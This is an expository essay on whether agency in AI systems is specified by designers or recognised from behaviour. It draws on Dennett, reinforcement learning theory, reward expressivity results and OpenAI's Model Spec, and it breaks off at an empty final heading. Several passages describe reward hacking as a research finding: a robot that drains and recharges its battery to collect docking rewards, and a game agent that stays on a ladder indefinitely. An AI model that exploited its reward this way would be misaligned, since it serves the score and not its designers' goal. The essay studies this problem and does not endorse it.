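# Whether agency in AI systems can be specified in advance or must be recognised from behaviour

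## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue a goal. Engineers apply the word to robots that move objects, programs that play chess and language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Philosophers disagree about what else agency requires. Some require only a certain kind of behaviour, while others reserve the term for beings that act for reasons.

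Designers usually call a system an agent before it has run, once they have specified a goal and the actions it may take. An observer who has no specification can watch what the system does, perhaps interfere with it a little, and then judge whether attributing goals to it helps to explain its behaviour. The designer and the observer usually agree. They conflict when a trained system does something its designer did not foresee, or when a program that nobody meant as an agent begins to behave like one. It is unclear whose judgement should then be accepted.

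### The parts of a reinforcement learning system

Much of the argument about designed agency concerns reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto (2018) distinguish the agent, which learns and makes decisions, from the environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and is in a new state.

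Their example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It distinguishes only two states, a high battery and a low one. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to its base and recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

A system's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that gives each possible action a probability in each state, so a policy may be partly random. The reward function is the rule, usually written by the designer, that gives a number to each state or action. The reward signal is the number the system receives at a given step, which can differ from the number the reward function should give. If the robot's counter sticks and registers every can twice, the signal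 is wrong even though the reward function is still the one the designer wrote.

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the total of the rewards still to come, and in the most commonly studied version later rewards count for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action taken at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a can collected at once adds 1 to the return, and a can collected ten steps later adds about 0.35. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so a trip to the charger, which brings no reward itself, would never be worthwhile. The trip's value is instrumental because it comes from the cans the robot can collect afterwards. Many systems also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state or action.

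During training, the program adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives. Deployment is the period when people use the trained system. Developers often freeze the policy at that point, so the reward function no longer affects what the system does. With its policy frozen, the can-collecting robot would behave the same if someone deleted the reward calculation. The system's goal can therefore mean two things. The specified goal is what the designer wrote down or meant the system to pursue, and the learned goal is what the trained system actually pursues, including in situations that were not part of its training.

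Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If it is right, whoever writes a reward function has written a goal. But the hypothesis is about how well rewards can represent goals, so one can accept it and still doubt that a system trained on a reward acquires that goal. The formalism also doesn't fix the boundary between an agent and its environment. Sutton and Barto count whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, which usually includes a robot's motors and sensors, but they allow the boundary to be drawn in different places for different purposes.

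### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of agency from the observer's side. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person might predict the next move of a chess-playing computer, and distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

In the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of nature. Mass, shape and friction are enough to predict how a stone will roll down a slope, and supposing that the stone wants to reach the bottom would add nothing. In principle, one could also predict the chess computer's move by tracing the electrical energy through its circuits until it printed the move, though Dennett thought the labour pointless.

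To take the design stance is to assume that a thing's parts have functions and will work. Someone who knows that a thermostat turns off the boiler at a set temperature can predict when the boiler will stop without knowing whether the thermostat uses a metal strip or a chip. If the device breaks, the prediction fails and the predictor has to reason from physics instead.

Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then expect it to do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. A human opponent predicts a chess program this way by asking what the best move would be, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the program has. Dennett observed that by 1971 the best chess machines were too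 complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so a designer playing one was in much the same position as any other opponent.

The same object can be described from more than one stance. Describing the thermostat from the intentional stance, Bennett says in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65 and thought that closing the switch would warm it. This description is harmless, but an engineer learns nothing new from it, since there are few facts to connect about a device with one sensor and one switch. Bennett contrasts the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, prompted by many different sensory inputs. Saying that the animal wants food connects facts that a physiological account would leave separate.

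An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it fits everything. Dennett (1981) raises this objection himself in *True Believers*, using the example of a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, and so it stays put. Dennett replies that this description adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match. Researchers who build software agents adopted both the objection and the reply. In *Agents as Intentional Systems*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's description of a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is coherent, but it is useless for the same reason as the lectern's. They conclude that an agent is a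 system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

A difficulty with that conclusion is that a machine could, it seems, stop being an agent because somebody had studied it, since they also remark that the more people know about a system, the less they need to explain it by beliefs and wants. Dennett had tried to block this implication by arguing that the decision to adopt the stance is free, but the facts about its success or failure "are perfectly objective". He imagined Martians who could predict every particle on Wall Street, including the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares. If they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they would have missed a real pattern. On this account, agency comes in degrees, but the degree is not a matter of opinion. If a thermostat could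 also see whether occupants were shivering, knew some geography and had to buy its own fuel, its states would be harder to interpret as being about anything except the temperature of that room. Dennett denied that there is any single point in this progression at which it starts to have real beliefs. It is unsettled how far the verdict still depends on the person judging, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explicitly calls the question observer-relative.

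### What agency is, how to detect it and how to make it

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, complains that philosophers of action have mostly asked when a piece of behaviour is something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens to it. That is reasonable for healthy adult humans, since nobody doubts that they are agents, but for a machine one has to ask first whether it can act at all. Wong also separates the question of what makes a system an agent from the question of when anyone is entitled to call it one. A designer has a third, practical question, which is what can be produced deliberately.

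The can-collecting robot shows why they should be kept separate, though they are easily confused. Suppose a designer trains it with the rewards described above, and training settles on a simple policy of searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low. Another programmer, who has never heard of reinforcement learning, types those two rules by hand into an identical machine. The two robots now act the same way in both states they can distinguish.

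No amount of watching will tell the two robots apart. Whether they differ in agency depends on what agency is. If it consists in a pattern of behaviour, both are agents or neither is. If it requires having learned from reward, or having internal value estimates, the trained robot may be an agent while its twin is not, although nobody could discover this by watching them. The two builders also deliberately specified different things. The programmer fixed the behaviour completely and wrote no goal in the code, while the designer wrote a goal, in the form of rewards, and left training to determine the behaviour, which might have turned out differently.

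Answering yes to one question therefore does not commit someone to answering yes to the others. A person can consistently hold that agency lies in internal organisation, that behaviour is often the only available evidence of it, and that a designer can try to create it and fail. Dennett claimed both that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable by the intentional strategy, and that only the success of that strategy can confirm that beliefs are present. The second claim, which is about evidence rather than the nature of belief, is much easier to accept and does not entail the first.

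### Attributed from behaviour or fixed by design

One position is that people attribute agency on the basis of behaviour, and that there is no further fact for them to get right or wrong. This view is attractive because it applies to animals, machines and extraterrestrials without first settling what they are made of or whether they are conscious, and because it lets agency come in degrees. It also gives a designer's claim that a program is an agent no special authority, since calling it one doesn't make it more predictable. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay for people who work on AI safety, applies the view to present-day systems. It recommends asking how much sense it makes to model a given system as an agent, instead of debating whether the systems they build will be agents. The essay concedes, however, that understanding a system's internal mechanism seems the best guide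 to what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. This is a large concession, because those are the cases where a designer most wants to know what the system is trying to do.

The opposing position is that a designer can fix agency in advance. Designers know which outcomes earn reward, what information the program receives and which actions it can take, while an observer has to guess. On this view, a system built to choose its actions by expected reward is directed at a goal by construction, even early in training, when it performs so badly that no observer would credit it with one. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends a strong form of this position. It argues that model-free agents can intend outcomes because they "necessarily have a reward function", even though they have no internal model of how the world will respond and so cannot predict what their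 actions will change.

Wong draws a related contrast between a physiologist, who looks for the mechanisms that make action possible, and a field biologist meeting a new species, who has only its behaviour to go on. The designer resembles the physiologist, except that the physiologist examines a finished animal, while the designer was already confident before the system was built.

The standard AI textbook, by Russell and Norvig, approaches agency from the builder's point of view. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Russell and Norvig tell the builder to begin by specifying the task as fully as possible, which means the performance measure (the designer's standard of success), the environment, the actuators and the sensors. A rational agent selects the action it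 should expect to do best by the performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knew at the start. Rationality is a target for the builder here, whereas in Dennett's work it is an assumption that the observer makes to get a prediction and gives up if the predictions keep failing.

Wong objects that Russell and Norvig start from an "entirely undefended premise" that artificial systems are agents. The objection fits the way the field talks, but their chapter is more guarded. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They note that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but would learn nothing by it. Dennett says nearly the same about the lectern, and the words "can be viewed as" already make the builder's definition depend on an observer. But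 the definition excludes almost nothing. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's lecture slides based on the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots, whereas Dennett treats the thermostat as about the most degenerate case worth anyone's attention.

Dennett in turn gave design a larger role than his reputation suggests. He wrote in 1981 that the intentional stance works on a thermostat because engineers designed it so that people could easily understand and operate it from that stance. A decade earlier he had described AI research as starting from a problem stated in terms of information and decisions, and working towards a design. Builders thus use the vocabulary of beliefs and goals before there is any behaviour to interpret, and it is debatable whether the intentional stance needs observed behaviour.

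Still, a goal in a specification belongs first to the designer. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two versions of Dennett's design stance. In the weaker version, one assumes only that the parts of a machine have functions. In the stronger version, one also assumes that a designer with beliefs and aims gave them those functions, which means taking the intentional stance towards the designer. Knowing what a machine is for, in this stronger sense, means knowing something about its designer, and it does not settle whether the machine has aims of its own.

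Learning widens the gap between what designers specify and what a system does. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that programmers typically understand ordinary software in terms of what they designed it to execute. The designers of a trained system write its reward function and training procedure, but not its policy. They therefore know how the system learned, but may know much less about what it learned to do.

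## Writing the goal before the system exists

A designer who leaves the policy to training still has to state the goal of the training. Some designers store goals in the program as data, some write instructions in ordinary language, and many write a reward function. The choice affects how precisely they can state the goal and how much of its meaning the system has to infer.

### Goals as data and goals in words

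The most literal way to give a program a goal is to write one into its memory. Programmers do this when they build belief-desire-intention agents, whose design follows the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the cycle that such a program repeats. The program reads its sensors and revises its beliefs, which are stored statements about the world. It uses its beliefs and current intentions to generate desires, the states of the world it should bring about. A filter drops the desires that its beliefs make unrealistic and turns the rest into intentions, which, unlike desires, must be consistent with one another. Each intention starts a plan, which in most of these programs someone wrote beforehand.

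The can-collecting robot, programmed this way, might believe that its battery is low and that there is a can in the kitchen, and desire both to fetch the can and to keep its battery from running flat. The filter keeps only the second desire, and the program starts its recharging plan. An engineer can open the program and read what the robot is trying to do, which is seldom possible with a trained system. But the labels are little evidence that the entries are goals, because the robot would behave exactly the same if the engineer renamed the list of desires "list 7". If the entries are goals at all, it is because the rest of the program picks plans to achieve them and drops any entry that looks unachievable.

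Such a program can pursue only the goals that its designer put into its vocabulary, and usually only by the plans its designer supplied. Instructions in words are far less restrictive. An elaborate example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company did this because models need to understand people's intentions and values to show good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also retired much of the document's detailed guidance on style.

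The Spec divides the right to set goals among OpenAI, developers and users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A "chain of command" determines which instruction takes priority when instructions conflict. A new subsection covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

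Care, in the Spec's sense, includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. Adding that to the robot's list of desires would have no effect. A designer can express it in written instructions only because the model reading them already understands a great deal. "Faithfulness to human intent" gives a model little guidance unless the model can work out what the human intended, so much of the goal's content depends on abilities that the text does not supply.

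### When a reward can stand for a goal

Applying a reward function takes no understanding, since the function only has to output a number at each step. The hard question is whether those numbers can express the goal. According to Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, they always can. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this is true.

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the preferences must also cover lotteries over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, the goal's holder prefers the histories it produces. The reward hypothesis then becomes the mathematical claim that, for any such preferences, some reward function and discount rate will rank all policies in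 the same order. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward function and discount rate exist if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

Four of them come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the holder prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
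- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that obey these four have a utility function, u, whose expected value ranks the lotteries. That already gives a reward of a kind, because the designer could pay the robot at each step the increase in the utility of its history so far. But someone would then have to remember the whole history to calculate it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step, and this requires the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, for any first step t and any two continuations A and B,

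u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A means t followed by A, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. What happens first may shrink the difference between two futures or wipe it out, but it may never reverse it. Given all five axioms, the utility of a history splits into the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Whoever writes a Markov reward function has therefore accepted all five, knowingly or not.

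Bowling and colleagues first prove the theorem for what they call subjective goals, where the agent holds the preferences and can compute the reward from its own observations. They then extend it to objective goals, where the preferences belong to a designer who has separate observations and may see more than the agent. For example, the can-collecting robot's designer might watch the office through a camera and care whether visitors find it tidy. The robot distinguishes only two battery levels, so it cannot perceive this. The designer would compute the reward from the camera picture and send the robot the number.

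In both cases, the same axioms apply to whoever holds the preferences. When the designer holds them, the proof does not require the robot to prefer tidy offices or anything else. A later section discusses the separate question of whether the reward function is also the system's own desire.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. In the simplest version, Alice sorts all the policies Bob could follow into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Her reward function succeeds if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible return and every other policy earns less.

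One task they give is "always move in the same direction". Suppose the robot is on a three-by-three grid, where it can start in any cell and observes only which cell it is in. In each cell it can move left, right, up or down, so there are 4⁹, or 262,144, fixed policies. Four are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down.

Suppose Alice finds rewards that make "always right" and "always up" both earn the maximum from every cell. Then moving right must be a best move in the bottom-left cell, and moving up must be a best move in the bottom-middle cell. A robot that moves right from the first cell and then up from the second has made a best move each time, so it also earns the maximum, even though it has turned. Alice cannot penalise the turn, because the reward depends only on the current cell and move, not on where the robot came from. Once all four acceptable policies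 are optimal, every move in every cell is a best move, so all 262,144 policies are optimal. If the robot always starts in the same cell, as in Abel and colleagues' definition, the task fails instead because policies that differ only in cells the robot never reaches earn the same return under any reward.

Bowling and colleagues rule out one kind of failure because the two policies produce identical histories, so there is no basis for preferring one to the other. The other kind violates the fifth axiom, as they show with a similar task in a two-state world. On the grid, Alice prefers going right next if the first step was right, and going up next if it was up, so the first step reverses her ranking of the same two futures. They also doubt that a list of acceptable policies is a good definition of a goal, because Bob would only have to carry out one policy from Alice's list, and they think intelligence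 involves more computation than that.

Alice can easily fix this by letting the robot observe its last move, since a reward of 1 for repeating that move then expresses the task. More generally, Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that rewards with several separate components can pick out every non-degenerate set of fixed policies. A designer could instead use *linear temporal logic*, writing conditions such as "always" or "eventually". This can express some orderings of policies that Markov rewards cannot, but *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that Markov rewards can also express some that linear temporal logic cannot.

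Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a known environment or determines that none exists. But some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments and no single one that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know exactly where Bob will operate before she can write down what she wants.

### The objection to a single number

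Even a robot with plenty of memory needs a reward that puts everything its designer cares about on one scale. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that this excludes some goals people really have. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of outcomes, yet people may find happiness and justice incomparable, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. This differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between the walk and the breakfast would choose the breakfast if it got slightly better, while someone who finds them incomparable might not. Even if a designer declines to rank two such outcomes, the reward function ranks them by assigning a number to each.

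A goal that includes a limit on risk can violate independence. Suppose the robot should collect as many cans as possible while keeping its average risk of a flat battery at or below 10%. A careful policy collects five cans at a risk of 10%, and a reckless one collects eight at 20%, so the designer prefers the careful one. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and, if it lands heads, stays on its charger, with no cans and no risk. The careful policy then averages 2.5 cans at 5%, and the reckless one averages 4 cans at 10%, which is within the limit. The designer now prefers the reckless policy, although both were combined with the same chance of staying on the charger, so no reward maximised on average can represent this goal.

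Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things have goals of this limited kind. An animal must keep its temperature and acidity between lethal limits, but beyond that it has no reason to maximise either. They accept that several drives can sometimes be reduced to one number, but they think a drive that works as a constraint is hard to reduce in this way. This argument is stronger than their argument against the completeness axiom, which is that organisms in different ecological niches have no common ranking ("grass does not preclude grasshoppers"). The axiom concerns how one holder of preferences compares outcomes, so the lack of a ranking between grass and grasshoppers does not show that a grasshopper's own preferences have gaps.

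Michael DeWeese gave the opposite reply in a March 2026 discussion, which Hadi reports in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*. He argued that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as a beach walk and an apple. On this view, apparent violations of the axioms come from the shortcuts that limited brains take. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry different signals about different features, which counts against a single currency. Even if DeWeese is right about brains, a designer's reward function might not capture what the designer wants, because people might express their goals badly in numbers.

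*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) keeps rewards without treating them as the goals themselves. It compares a reward function to a sentence, and the preferences the function induces over policies to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two functions with different numbers can mean the same thing if they rank policies identically. Some languages for goals can express more than Markov rewards. Lexicographic languages, for example, can put one aim absolutely above another. Markov rewards remain attractive because they suit dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation that many learning methods rely on. A designer may reasonably choose a less expressive language that a machine can learn from, but should then check which preferences it cannot express.

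### Rewarding the means

Even a designer who can express the goal perfectly as a reward may do better to give the system a different one. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes between the reward a system learns from and the measure by which a designer, or evolution, judges the system's whole history. It defines the optimal reward function as the one that makes a given learner, in a given range of environments, score best on that measure. In the paper's computer experiments, rewards found by automated search could beat a reward based on the measure alone, because learners have limits. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) notes that evolved reward functions often reward useful steps as well as final results because this speeds up learning, and that biologists explain the hardwired desires for food and play in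 a similar way.

Suppose the designer of the can-collecting robot judges it only by how many cans it collects. A full charge lasts about ten searches, and each search brings in one can. If the robot looks only at the next reward and is rewarded only for cans, it will never recharge. If the designer adds a reward of 5 for docking with a low battery, the same robot recharges in time and collects far more cans. The better reward therefore includes docking, which the designer values only as a way to get more cans.

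Marklund and colleagues show how badly a system can perform when its reward is misspecified. In their simplest example, a system moves between a common state, where it earns 0, a means, where it loses 1, and an end, where it earns a large reward before returning to the common state. It can stay at the means indefinitely, but it takes a long time to leave the common state. Suppose the end is worth 100 and the system has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step. The best policy keeps moving and earns about 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 5, that policy earns about 1.03 per step by the faulty reward, while staying at the means earns 5. A system that maximises the faulty reward therefore stays at the means permanently and loses 1 per step by the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

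They prove that this happens for any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value, once the end is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The mixing can also arise unintentionally. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, but someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may only want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose between single steps according to where each leads, a standard learning method returns the value function as if it were the reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely.

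These findings are compatible because an optimal reward is optimal only for a particular learner. If the can-collecting robot is given more foresight and a way to drain its own battery, it drains and docks all day and collects nothing, because alternating between the two earns 2.5 per step, while collecting cans and recharging when necessary earns about 1.4. The designer's reward worked because the first robot was too short-sighted to exploit it. Abel and Ho describe a known repair using the example of a runner who wants to beat yesterday's time. The runner must also mind getting slower, or they could keep gaining by slowing down and improving again. Similarly, if the robot loses exactly as much reward for draining its battery as it earns for docking, the cycle earns nothing overall, and the robot's behaviour depends on the reward for cans.

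### Whose goal it is

A designer can deliberately write a reward that differs from the goal so that the system serves the goal better. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own. It is therefore unclear in what sense, if any, a specified goal belongs to the system.

The philosopher Elena Popa argues in *Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that an AI system's agency depends on human agency. Popa grants that such a system can identify and pursue goals, but only by relying on the human goals and values in its design, and concludes that moral responsibility stays with people. On this view, a goal's human origin is part of what makes the machine an agent. Enactivists, who hold that minds belong to living things that actively maintain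 themselves, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a system has no stake in reaching a goal somebody else imposed, so the goal is not its own.

Hamidi and Deacon, who work on artificial life, draw a related contrast between bacteria and artificial learners. A bacterium swims towards nutrients and regulates its acidity, which serves its survival and replication. An artificial learner gets its reward function from an engineer. If the can-collecting robot collects no cans for a month, nothing happens to it unless someone unplugs it, whereas a bacterium that stops regulating its acidity dies.

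However, an outside origin cannot disqualify the robot's goal, because no animal chose to feel hunger, and Hamidi and Deacon themselves trace animals' drives back to evolution. Enactivists have to rely instead on what a goal does for the animal or machine that has it. But an engineer could build a machine that finds its own power and repairs its own parts, and its goals might then count as its own even though the engineer specified them all. Enactivists could reply that the machine must also produce and sustain itself as a living body does, but a designer could try to build that too, although it would be much harder.

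Popa's account explains responsibility better than it explains behaviour. People chose the robot's reward and deployed the robot, so it makes sense to hold them accountable for the result. It is less clear what human goals explain when a trained system steadily pursues something nobody intended. The designers' goals would not help anyone predict what the system will do next, even if one can say it acts because of them.

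The designer has certainly produced a standard of success, and that standard can be complete before anything meets it. OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec as it stood before the October revision and measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Reuters, OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. A reward function likewise scores any policy, including that of an untrained robot that wanders at random. The robot does not try to raise its score merely because someone can calculate it, and whether it ever tries depends on how its builders use the standard to shape it.

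## Judging agency from how a system was trained

Training links a system's behaviour to the scores it receives from a reward function, and some philosophers think this history decides whether the system is an agent. On their view, the trained can-collecting robot could be an agent even though its hand-programmed twin is not.

Suppose a bird sees a red pellet and pecks at it. Seeing the pellet sets off the peck, but it does not explain why the bird pecks at red pellets rather than flying away from them. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, the philosopher Dretske (2004) calls the event that sets off a behaviour its triggering cause, and whatever gave the trigger that effect a structuring cause. Here the structuring cause lies in the bird's past. It pecked at red pellets while exploring, found them good to eat, and so came to peck at them regularly.

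For Dretske, an action is behaviour governed by thought, and only learning can put thought in charge. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, restates the theory as three conditions:

- The system has a type of internal state that is correlated with some feature of its environment.
- It learns to produce a certain type of behaviour when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state is correlated with the feature.

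The bird's visual system enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view. If that state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would seldom have brought food, and the bird would not have learned to do so. The correlation between the state and red pellets therefore helps to explain why the bird pecks now. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets, and even that being in it amounts to believing that there are red pellets ahead. A thermostat also has a state that tracks the temperature and turns on the heating, but an engineer connected that state to the heating, so the thermostat does not act.

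### An image classifier that meets the conditions

Butlin objects that these conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, the network gave each category a probability for each image. The training program compared this output with the correct label and adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine how its units affect one another, to make the right answer more likely.

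After AlexNet had been trained on enough images, some pattern of its activity was correlated with pictures of pandas and caused the output "panda". Training preserved this causal link because of the correlation, so all three conditions hold. Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything. It can do its job well or badly, but so can a heart, which is not an agent. Dretske might not have accepted the example, since he wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent because intelligence has to come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had already discussed neural networks that learn.

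AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. Its answer to one image did not affect which image came next. A reinforcement learner gets only a reward, which does not specify the correct output, and its outputs help determine what it encounters next, as when the can-collecting robot goes to recharge.

Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

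### How credit reaches an earlier choice

Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, shows what this sensitivity involves. The program keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action it calculates

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached and a′ is the action with the highest estimate there. The result is the temporal-difference error. If it is positive, the action has turned out better than the program estimated, so the program raises Q(s, a). If it is negative, the program lowers it.

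Suppose the can-collecting robot starts each shift in a lobby with five cans. It can pick them up, which earns 5 and ends the shift, or walk to the kitchen, which earns nothing. In the kitchen it can pick up ten cans, which earns 10 and ends the shift. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error.

On the robot's first trip to the kitchen, the error for walking is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, since nothing has yet told the program that the kitchen is worth visiting. The robot then picks up the ten cans. The error for that action is 10, so its estimate rises to 5. On the second trip, the error for walking is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for walking rises to 2.25. Walking itself has still earned nothing, but it now gets some of the credit for what it makes possible. If the robot tries both options equally often, its estimates change as follows:

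| Tries of each option | Pick up the lobby cans | Walk to the kitchen | Pick up the kitchen cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 4.38 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 4.69 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

The lobby cans still look better after two tries, but walking looks better after three, and the gap widens as the estimates approach 5 for the lobby cans and 9 for walking. The robot learns this only if it sometimes tries the option that looks worse. If it had always taken the action with the highest estimate once the first round was over, it would have picked up the lobby cans forever. The better choice also depends on the discount rate. With γ at 0.4, walking would be worth only 4, and the robot would be right to stay in the lobby.

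A supervised system could learn the same choice without any of this. Someone would show it the lobby, with "walk" as the correct answer, and it would learn to walk even if its training never included the ten cans.

### Which learners count as agents

Q-learning passes Butlin's test, and so does DQN, a Q-learning system that used a neural network to estimate Q-values and reached human-level performance on Atari video games. DQN received the pixels on the screen and the game score. A move that scored nothing could still get a high estimated Q-value if it led to a position where points were available.

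Other reinforcement learners pass the test in different ways. A model-based learner learns a model of what its actions lead to. R-Max, for example, records in tables which state follows each action and how much reward to expect in each state, then searches ahead for the best sequence of actions. With the lobby and kitchen in its tables, it would find that walking to the kitchen and then picking up cans earns more than picking up the nearest ones, provided it looked at least two steps ahead. Monte Carlo control keeps no such model. It records how much reward followed each choice over the rest of the shift, averages the results over many shifts and comes to favour the choices with better averages. The robot would learn to choose walking without representing that walking leads to the kitchen, but the effects of walking would still have shaped its policy.

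Butlin generally excludes programs that solve bandit problems. The robot would face a bandit problem if it chose every morning between two bins with varying numbers of cans, and someone refilled both overnight. It would have to learn which bin is better on average, but its choice would never affect what it found the next day. Butlin also excludes pure planners, which calculate the best policy from a model the programmer has supplied, because they learn nothing.

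This exclusion is more surprising. If R-Max learns its tables perfectly and a programmer types identical ones into a planner, the two programs can run the same search and reach the same decision, yet Butlin counts only R-Max as an agent. Butlin excludes planners because they have little autonomy, in Russell and Norvig's sense of independence from their designers' knowledge. The chess computer that Dennett used to introduce the intentional stance would presumably not count either, if, like other chess programs of its day, it searched ahead using rules and evaluations that programmers had written.

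Before training, a reinforcement learner may choose its moves at random, and Butlin does not count those as actions. The system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. It remains one if engineers then freeze its policy, because its outputs still result from that learning. Butlin considers defining agents by their capacity to learn, which would include the untrained system and exclude the frozen one, but he prefers to start from what makes an output an action. On his account, writing a reward function and building the robot are not enough to make an agent, which conflicts with the view that a learner has intentions simply because it has a reward function.

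History also matters to Butlin because it can set standards of success. Many philosophers of biology hold that the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping it. Learning from feedback similarly preserves features of a system because of their effects, so AlexNet's weights can have functions. Butlin thinks whole systems acquire goals only when learning also uses the relation between what the system does and what happens next. If someone empties the kitchen after the robot's policy is frozen, the robot will walk there, find nothing, and so fail by a standard set in its training, even though it can no longer learn from the failure.

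### A copy that behaves the same

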